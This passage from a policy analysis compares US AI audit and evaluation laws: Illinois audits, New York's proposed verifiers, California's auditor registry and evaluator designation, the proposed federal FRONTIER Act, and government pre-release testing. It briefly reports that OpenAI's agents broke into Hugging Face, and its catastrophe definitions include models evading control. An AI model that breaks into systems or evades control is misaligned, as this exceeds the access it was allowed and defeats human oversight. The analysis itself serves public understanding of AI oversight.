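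The developer can redact information to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what it removed and why. The first version of the bill would have let the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency request a copy of the audit report with only the redactions that federal law required. The final Act lets the developer make the same redactions in the state's copy as in the public one.

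The attorney general may therefore know only what the company publishes about an audit on its website. If the hacking test is a trade secret, the state might learn that the company deviated from its framework without learning by how much. A court could order the company to produce the full report during a lawsuit, but the attorney general would need grounds to sue first. The Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some of them. The Act also protects employees who report violations to the attorney general from retaliation.

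Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's main penalties. A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, publish a required document or follow the framework. A critical audit report isn't a violation by itself, but it may well describe one. The Act doesn't let the state block a model's release because of a bad audit, and it sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

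These penalties are small for the companies they apply to. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million penalty is 0.03% of revenue, while the maximum under the EU's AI Act would be a hundred times as much. A developer might even save money by skipping an expensive audit, although the publicity would probably cost it more than the penalty.

### When federal rules could replace the Illinois audit

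A developer may comply with designated federal rules instead of the Illinois Act, but only if those rules require independent third-party audits of the developer's catastrophic risk assessment and safety incident reporting. The audit requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, and the federal rules must also match the Act's incident reporting and its approach to catastrophic risk. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency decides which rules qualify and lists them on its website. A developer that chooses this route and breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois Act.

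In the first version of the bill, federal rules could replace only the incident-reporting section. The 19 May rewrite let them replace the whole Act and added the audit condition. Without that condition, a federal law that required no audits might have ended the Illinois audit requirement. Under the final text, federal testing by government staff would not meet the condition, because it specifies third-party audits.

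The clause can't protect the Act from Congress, which could pre-empt state AI laws whether or not it put anything in their place.

### New York's proposed verifiers

On 15 May 2026, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced S10373, a bill that would add an annual outside review to the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill went to the Committee on Internet and Technology. It had not become law by 8 July, the date of Crowell & Moring's comparison, and its progress since then is unclear. If it doesn't pass before New York's two-year legislative term ends in December, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

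S10373 would fix several weaknesses in the Illinois audit. From 2029, developers could hire only verifiers accredited by the state office that administers the RAISE Act. The office could also restrict verifiers' staff from moving directly to jobs at the developers. The office and the attorney general could inspect the unredacted report on request, and the verifier would publish the summary instead of the developer.

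The verifier would also have to identify parts of the framework that are too unclear to check, and decide whether the developer's redactions were lawful. If the company in the earlier example promised to act only when hacking ability was "concerning", the verifier would have to report that the promise was untestable. The bill would make New York's compliance review more reliable than Illinois's, but it wouldn't require the verifier to assess the framework's adequacy, such as whether a clear threshold was safe.

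### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, though they had disagreed about an earlier Illinois bill, SB 3444. WIRED reports that the bill would have let AI companies avoid liability for catastrophic harm. In April, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI backed it, while Anthropic opposed it and supported a separate bill on safety plans and incident reporting. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later said that the company's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield.

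Both companies already publish frameworks and work with outside evaluators, so the audit will probably cost them less than it costs a competitor starting from nothing. They also have reason to prefer similar state laws to fifty different ones. CNHI, a news group, reports that industry lobbyists urged legislators to create a "de facto" national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have now effectively created one, because frontier developers operate in all three. For these reasons, the companies' endorsements are weak evidence that the audit will be strict, even if they are sincere.

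*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), published while the Illinois bill awaited signature, reports that President Donald Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. Only Congress or the courts, not a presidential warning, could invalidate a state law. Akerman thinks the bill's drafters kept it narrow partly to avoid constitutional and political fights. Capitol News Illinois reports that at the signing, Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for the lack of a federal law and called many of them "captive to special interests".

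The technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The Chamber of Progress called the audit requirement "all liability and no standards", according to da Costa in *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The group is right that auditors have no technical standard to follow, and two audit firms could reach different conclusions about the same company. The complaint about liability is less convincing, because each developer writes most of the promises the state can hold it to, and the penalties are low.

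The NYU centre supports the law but also wants substantive safety standards, which would give auditors firmer criteria than a company's own framework. The state's first opportunity to propose them may be the annual report that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency must produce by 1 January 2029. The agency can recommend changes to the Act in that report and may be able to draw on the first audits, at least in redacted form.

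## California: state approval of AI auditors without a duty to hire them

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws under which California will approve and register AI auditors, but neither law requires a company to hire one. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but lets each developer judge whether its auditor is competent.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating evaluators as independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from conducting certain audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) misleadingly calls the laws "new audit requirements". Sen. McNerney's office more accurately describes SB 813, his own bill, as a voluntary framework.

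### How an evaluator becomes an IVO

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets no deadline for the first designation. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment
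- has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- is free of operational or management dependence on the company it assesses.

As in Illinois, the company can choose and pay its evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. California allows payment at "reasonable market rates".

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The procedures must account for failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, inadequate documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Cybersecurity matters because an evaluator with access to unreleased models is an attractive target for thieves.

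The agency may have trouble spotting most of these problems. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding, but it doesn't have to name the companies it assessed or describe its findings. Unless the agency asks for more, it will probably learn of a careless assessment only when someone complains.

### The auditor registry

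AB 1405 applies to any audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering.

Testing whether a model can write malware probably wouldn't require an evaluator to register. But METR probably would have to register if it checked whether Anthropic had followed its own frontier AI framework, because California law requires Anthropic to comply with that framework.

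Auditors must give the agency a description of their services, any accreditations they hold, the California laws they audit against and the standards they apply. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. The law doesn't require auditors to show they are competent before they register, so registration is much weaker than accreditation, while designation under SB 813 is closer to it.

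Registration could still be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 100 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $50,000 a year. Under the law, fees can't exceed the scheme's reasonable costs, but they don't have to cover all of them, so legislators could subsidise small evaluators.

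Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

- They may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. A reasonable fee doesn't count as such a relationship by itself.
- They may not audit their own work, such as a control they designed for the company.
- Individual auditors may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.
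- A firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had a material role in the matters under audit.

An auditor may not stop its employees from reporting suspected violations of AB 1405 to the attorney general, the labor commissioner or the agency, and may not retaliate against those who do. Members of the public can also report misconduct through the agency's website.

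The agency may investigate these reports. It can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor written reasons and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 sets no fines and no specific penalty for conducting audits without registering, so the state would presumably have to rely on other laws to stop unregistered auditors.

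Licensed accountants must also register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and audit report contents if they follow California's accountancy law and their profession's code of conduct and attestation standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has violated AB 1405, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates.

Exempting accountants from the independence requirements is reasonable, because they have detailed rules of their own and can lose their licences for breaking them. The exemption from the reporting requirements is harder to justify, because other auditors must suggest remedies for each deficiency where appropriate and describe what they could not assess. An accountant's report in the profession's usual form may include much less about either.

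### The one audit California requires

Under Section 8898.4 of SB 813, no one who develops, deploys or operates AI has to engage an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo a covered audit. Other laws can still require this, and Governor Newsom signed one such law the day after he signed SB 813.

That law, SB 1119, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Tobey, Carr and Atleson, lawyers at DLA Piper, report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that no other US law requires independent child safety audits of these products. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that allow children to use their chatbots need a first audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if the product launches later, and another every two years. They also need an audit before any major change that increases the risk to children. Operators with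 less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

The operator must send the attorney general a summary of the audit and publish a shorter summary. The attorney general can obtain the audit report "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and privacy. An operator that violates the law faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if the violation was intentional.

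SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section. The longer one would have set its own rules on auditors' independence and competence, but it applies only if AB 1405 does not become law. The version that will apply leaves those rules to AB 1405, but an operator can meet the first deadline with an audit done in 2028, before auditors have to register. SB 1119 would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but AB 1405's detailed rules would not apply to an unregistered auditor. The agency could reduce this gap in coverage by opening the registry early, though it couldn't require auditors to join before 2029.

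### What an audit is worth in a lawsuit

Under section 8898.4, failing to meet a standard under SB 813 doesn't by itself make a company liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a standard "identified under this chapter" is relevant but not conclusive.

Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers questions about medicines. In March 2029 a registered auditor reports that the company's testing followed one of these standards and that the assistant's advice on doses was reliable. The auditor also finds that the company tested too few drug combinations and recommends testing more. The company puts this off. In June the assistant wrongly tells a man that two drugs are safe to take together, and he ends up in hospital and sues for negligence.

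The company would cite the audit as evidence of reasonable care, since it invited an outsider to check its work, followed a standard the state had identified and got good results on doses. The man's lawyers would cite the list of deficiencies to show that the company had known about the gap in its testing for three months. If the auditor also reported being unable to see records of real conversations, they would argue that the good results are weak evidence of how the product performs in everyday use. The judge or jury would weigh the audit with the other evidence.

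The man could have trouble getting the report, because AB 1405 requires the auditor to give it only to the company. But the auditor must keep the report and the evidence behind it for at least ten years, so the man's lawyers could ask a court to order its release.

Without an audit, the man would have had no warning from March to show the jury. A company that suspects its product has serious faults may therefore prefer not to have an auditor write them down. New York employers have a similar reason to avoid publishing a poor bias audit.

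A court could probably have treated the audit as relevant without section 8898.4, so the section's main effect is to stop the company from arguing that the audit settles the case. The state won't write its own standards under SB 813, so courts may have to decide which existing standards the state has "identified". The section also doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO, so an accounting firm that followed an identified standard could qualify. An IVO that used its own method might not, even if that method were better.

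### How the bills shrank

SB 813's sponsor, meaning the outside group that promoted it, was Fathom, a nonprofit that advocates independent verification of AI. The first version would have given developers much more in return for outside review, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show:

| Version | Who would set the criteria for verifiers | What verifiers would do | Effect in a lawsuit |
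|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Attorney general | Certify AI models and applications | Court presumes the developer of a certified product took reasonable care |
| June 2026 | New state commission | Judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum | None specified |
| Enacted | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks and identify suitable metrics | Audit is relevant but not conclusive |

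The presumption in the 2025 version was rebuttable, so the man in the medicine example might still have won by pointing to the warning in March. But without evidence like that, he could have lost simply because the assistant had a certificate. Private certifiers would have been granting legal protection, so developers would have had good reason to look for the most lenient one.

The June 2026 version dropped the presumption and proposed a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), its members would have included representatives of large AI businesses, small AI businesses, workers and civil society, an academic, the attorney general and the head of the accountancy board. The commission would have written a minimum standard for legal compliance and a voluntary "advanced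 safety standard", which had to address whether a company's safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate for the system's purpose.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven-member commission could know enough to judge standards in fields from health care to cybersecurity. The committee suggested adding staff or using working groups. It also proposed the clause making an audit relevant but not conclusive. The final version kept that clause and the working groups but dropped the commission.

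Dropping the commission answered the Chamber's objection but removed the most useful part of the bill. IVOs still have to show that they can assess risk, but the state no longer has to say how much risk is acceptable. The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 31 to 7 and the narrower final version 37 to 0.

AB 1405 also became weaker. A committee held the bill back in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. After the bill was revived in 2026, the registry's start date moved from 2027 to 2029. The 2025 version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

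The enacted law sets no waiting period before an auditor can work for a developer it has audited, and its rule on past employment covers only individuals who worked on the matters under audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

### Too early, or the necessary first step?

Business groups argued that California was regulating a profession that barely exists. The Business Software Alliance said that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' conduct and adequate resources, and it preferred impact assessments. According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality.

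Under AB 1405, auditors must follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", wording that allows for cases where there may be none. Being listed on the registry could also make an auditor look more reliable than it is, despite the notice that the state doesn't endorse it.

Supporters replied that somebody has to establish who is qualified before legislators can sensibly require audits. The Senate Judiciary Committee gave this as the bill's purpose, and the privacy group Oakland Privacy said a registry would help companies find auditors for risk assessments that California might soon require. The EU's experience supports this argument, since a shortage of approved assessors helped to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. But assessors also need customers, and although the chatbot law and the Illinois audits will create some demand for auditors,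 neither law requires an IVO. Evaluators may see little reason to apply for designation unless customers or insurers start asking for it or a later law requires it.

The other main objection was fragmentation. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed a California-specific system while national and international standards were still developing. The trade group TechNet pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that developers could face conflicting ideas of best practice.

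This argument was stronger against the June version, which would have had California write its own standards. The final law directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and, where practicable, to accept similar audits done for other purposes. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with an independent verification law, after Connecticut and Virginia. But Virginia has so far only asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. OpenAI supported both California bills while urging Congress to set national requirements.

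California legislators removed audit clauses from both SB 53 and a 2025 law on companion chatbots. The Assembly committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct audits, what standards apply and how to hold auditors accountable. The two laws on state approval of auditors provide much of that framework, though they leave most of the technical standards to others. A future bill could then require a company to hire a registered auditor or an IVO, and opponents would find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified.

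## The proposed FRONTIER Act and federal testing in the United States

No federal law requires AI developers to hire an outside evaluator, but the proposed FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would. Unlike Illinois's audit law, it would also make the largest developers pay a licensed assessor to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The federal government itself tests some models before release, under terms it hasn't published.

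Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House referred it to two committees that day. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported a month later that one of the Democratic sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September. As of early December, there seems to be no public report of a vote or an amended text. Even committee approval might not have led to a floor vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

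The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Passage now looks very unlikely, but the bill's supporters could reintroduce it, and it remains the most detailed federal plan for outside evaluation.

### Who would need which review

The bill applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their duties grow with their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

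| | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire an IVO to assess adequacy |

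A developer has to reach both thresholds, counting its affiliates. A start-up that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over the three years would need a compliance audit, although Illinois would exempt it because its revenue is too low. One that spent $12 billion but earned $40 million would need neither review.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is odd because the bill tells the official to consider improvements in efficiency. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the thresholds.

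The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois, and the auditor wouldn't need a licence. But the auditor would have access to staff and computer systems as well as documents, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. A developer that wrote itself an easy framework might therefore break the rules, which can't happen in Illinois.

### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

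An IVO would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed to the incident by helping to make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

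The obvious way to apply the test is to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the damage it would do, then compare the result with the benefits. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits over the next year, and the main danger is that it helps someone start an epidemic costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of the epidemic is below $20 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 2%. Different estimates of the benefits and damage give very different limits:

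| Expected benefits | Damage from the epidemic | Probability must be below |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $1 trillion | 2% |
| $60 billion | $1 trillion | 6% |
| $20 billion | $10 trillion | 0.2% |
| $60 billion | $10 trillion | 0.6% |

The probability is even harder to estimate. The IVO might guess that 20 people will seriously try to misuse the model in this way, that 10% of them will get past its safeguards, and that 0.5% of those will manage to start an epidemic. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of about 1%, which is under the 2% limit, so the model passes. But if each guess could be three times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from about 0.04% to more than 20%. Testing the model mainly improves the second guess, since no test can measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

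The developer would have an obvious reason to hire an IVO whose guesses were optimistic.

Better estimates wouldn't solve every problem with the test. The more useful a model is, the more danger the test allows, so a model with $200 billion in expected benefits could pass with an almost 20% chance of causing the trillion-dollar epidemic. A developer could also pass without adding a cheap safeguard. If a model has $20 billion in expected benefits and $10 billion in expected damage, it passes even without a $5 million filter that would halve the damage. It would make more sense to ask whether each further safeguard is worth its cost, as courts often do in negligence cases. The bill also doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those that existing models don't provide.

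The bill doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, and the Under Secretary could improve on it when setting minimum requirements for assessments. One option is to cap the probability of the worst outcomes regardless of the benefits, so that IVOs wouldn't have to estimate the benefits. Even rough numbers would be useful if IVOs had to show them, because an outside expert can dispute the figure of 20 attempts a year much more easily than a statement that the risk is low.

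### Getting a licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan describing its methods and how it will update them, how it will recommend corrections and check that the developer makes them, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan "adequate to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses reach the acceptable level. No existing method can ensure that, so an official who read the phrase strictly might license nobody. Expert panels on particular risks, such as biological weapons, would advise on granting and revoking licences.

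Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. The duty would never begin if nobody qualified, but licensing one small IVO would set the deadline for every very large developer, even if that IVO could take only one of them. The bill takes some account of a possible shortage by requiring the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

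Applicants would also have to show that they are independent of the whole AI industry, whereas California's designation scheme concerns dependence on the company being assessed. They would have to disclose their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. But the developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it, and very few companies would count as very large developers. An IVO with three such clients could get nearly all its income from the industry, even if none of its staff had ever worked in it.

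The bill bars compliance auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result. It has no such rule for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. It also doesn't limit how long an IVO may work for the same developer.

### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if it lost its independence. Revocation would also be mandatory if the IVO breached its duties under the bill or used methods that technology had made obsolete.

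The most unusual ground for revocation is that models the IVO verified turn out not to meet the acceptable level. To keep its licence, the IVO would have to show that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the models failed because the developer didn't make them.

This rule gives IVOs a strong reason to look for problems and put them in writing. An auditor in Illinois, by contrast, faces no penalty under the state's law for careless work. But the exception could distort IVOs' advice. If an IVO recommends a moderate safeguard, and the developer adds it but the model still proves unsafe, the IVO loses its licence. If it recommends something so strict that the developer refuses, it has a good defence whatever happens. A cautious IVO might therefore ask for more than it thinks necessary, and developers might learn to ignore its recommendations.

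Fees give an IVO a reason to be lenient, because a developer can replace a demanding one. The threat of revocation may also seem remote, since catastrophes are rare. If lax assessments left a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, an IVO would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. The Under Secretary could discover lax assessments earlier by ordering an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, so the threat's effect would depend largely on how often that happened.

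After a catastrophe, it would be hard to tell a careless IVO from an unlucky one. In the epidemic example, an IVO that correctly estimated the probability at 1% was right to pass the model, but about one in a hundred such models would still cause an epidemic. Under the bill, an IVO's licence depends on whether the model met the acceptable level, not on whether it caused harm, but few officials would want to defend that distinction after an epidemic. They might be equally reluctant to revoke the licence of the only IVO that several developers could use.

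### What the IVO sees and reports

The developer would have to give the IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to describe any material limits in its report. A developer that refused access could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Third-party evaluators currently have only the access that OpenAI and Anthropic choose to grant them at those companies.

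Reports would cover the developer's internal use of its models as well as released products. The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least every six months. If it delivered a report on 1 March, the later steps would follow quickly:

- By 15 March, the developer tells the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations.
- Within a week of that reply, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.
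- By 31 March, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own account, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The IVO would send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the delivered report before the government saw it. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could obtain the unredacted report and its supporting evidence. State attorneys general who opted in could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions that seemed too broad. In Illinois, the state normally gets the same redacted copy as the public.

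The rules are less clear for the simpler compliance audit. One provision gives the Under Secretary only a redacted copy of the auditor's report, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publication.

If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. Disobeying the order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

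However, the bill sets no penalty for ignoring the IVO unless a catastrophe is imminent. A developer could receive a report that its safeguards were inadequate, reply truthfully that it planned to change nothing, and release the model. It would face publicity and perhaps lawsuits. The Under Secretary would know about the problem but might have no power to act on it.

### Immunity for assessors

Under the bill, people harmed in a catastrophe generally couldn't sue the IVO that assessed the model. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A careless IVO would be immune, and so would a dishonest one if the catastrophe destroyed property without injuring anyone. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other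 emergency medical products from liability.

There is a reasonable case for some protection from liability. A small nonprofit could hardly insure itself against a $1 trillion claim, and without immunity the only applicants might be firms that had little to lose or didn't understand the risk. But the bill also sets no fine for IVOs that knowingly make misrepresentations, although it prohibits them, so revocation would be the main sanction for bad work. A cap on damages instead of immunity would have kept some financial pressure on IVOs to be careful.

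The immunity doesn't extend to developers or to the compliance auditors, who need no licence.

### The June draft and the dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft for comment on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

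The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

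The July bill kept the twice-yearly schedule only for IVO reports. Its limits on state law are narrower than the draft's but have no end date. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The state and city laws on outside review would fare differently:

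| Law | Likely effect of the bill |
|---|---|
| Illinois's annual audits | Probably unenforceable |
| California's designation of IVOs | Survives, because it is voluntary |
| California's registry of auditors | Probably survives, because it regulates auditors and not developers |
| California's child safety audits of chatbots | Survive under an exception for protecting minors |
| New York City's bias audits | Survive, because they regulate employers and don't concern catastrophic risk |

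Illinois could argue that its duty isn't "new" because the state enacted it before the federal law. But the bill would stop states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and its sponsors want uniform national standards, so a court might well reject that argument.

According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' summary presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Developers have an obvious interest in avoiding one. The patchwork is still small, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois resemble one another, but it could grow. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may move faster than Congress after the November elections, in which Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

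The better argument for a federal law is that no state requires an adequacy assessment. Giving up the Illinois audit for assessments by competent IVOs would probably make the largest developers safer. But the limits on state law would apply as soon as the bill became law. Developers would then have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire compliance auditors, and the IVO assessments would start later still. A short delay in pre-emption, until the federal duties began, would fix this with little burden on companies. The limits on state law would also protect developers too small for either federal review.

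Enforcement would depend heavily on the administration in office, since the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary. State attorneys general who opted in could partly compensate for a passive federal government by suing developers for the same penalties of up to $1 million a day.

### Supporters and critics

Fathom (2026), the nonprofit behind California's IVO law, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. Fathom's support isn't surprising, since the bill would make the group's central idea national law. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, praised the bill for regulating only a handful of companies.

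Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The article appeared in a trade publication for accountants, who could gain work from stricter audits, but its point about records is sound. The bill would require developers and IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting material for five years. It doesn't tell developers what to write down when they decide to release a model, so an IVO that arrived months later might find only the conclusion and not the reasons for it.

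After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models. The July text would let an IVO criticise weak containment but wouldn't require any particular protection.

The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). House Democrats rejected the June draft, and their party will then decide whether a new version gets a vote. President Donald Trump could still veto it, and so far he has preferred voluntary measures.

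### The government as evaluator

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, and they may know classified details of weapons that private evaluators can't see.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and early reactions focused on how little it required. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it laid the groundwork for a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* questioned whether the approach would work when companies couldn't tell what they would gain or lose by volunteering. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, was more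 worried about executive power, arguing that the order relied on broad discretion and tried to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

Heath's concern soon looked justified. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what US companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. After seeing Anthropic's models withdrawn for 19 days, other developers may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

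Nobody outside the process can judge how good the tests are, because the government hasn't published the framework. Conner lists several basic open questions, including which models the framework covers, who has seen its terms and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. Officials were still refusing to disclose details in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Test questions about weapons should stay secret, but that doesn't explain why officials are withholding the list of covered models or what happens when a model fails.

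The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this discretion with rules. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce would have to explain each order in writing, notify Congress within three days and offer the developer a hearing. Final orders would be public, apart from redactions, and a court could overturn them. By contrast, current US law largely exempts export-control decisions from the usual rules on public rulemaking and judicial review.

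These protections have gaps. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign army, might still be able to use export controls. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, which courts could review before a final order only on constitutional grounds. A 19-day suspension like Anthropic's could therefore end before a judge considered it.

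For now, the administration combines its own testing with self-policing by the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord, which promises outside auditing, internal controls and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

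Earlier that month Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", which illustrates the main weakness of relying on government evaluators, who are independent of the developers but answer to politicians who may want a particular result. A new federal task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is due to assess AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027, based on the 120-day schedule in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

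## China, South Korea and other countries: official assessment and optional certification

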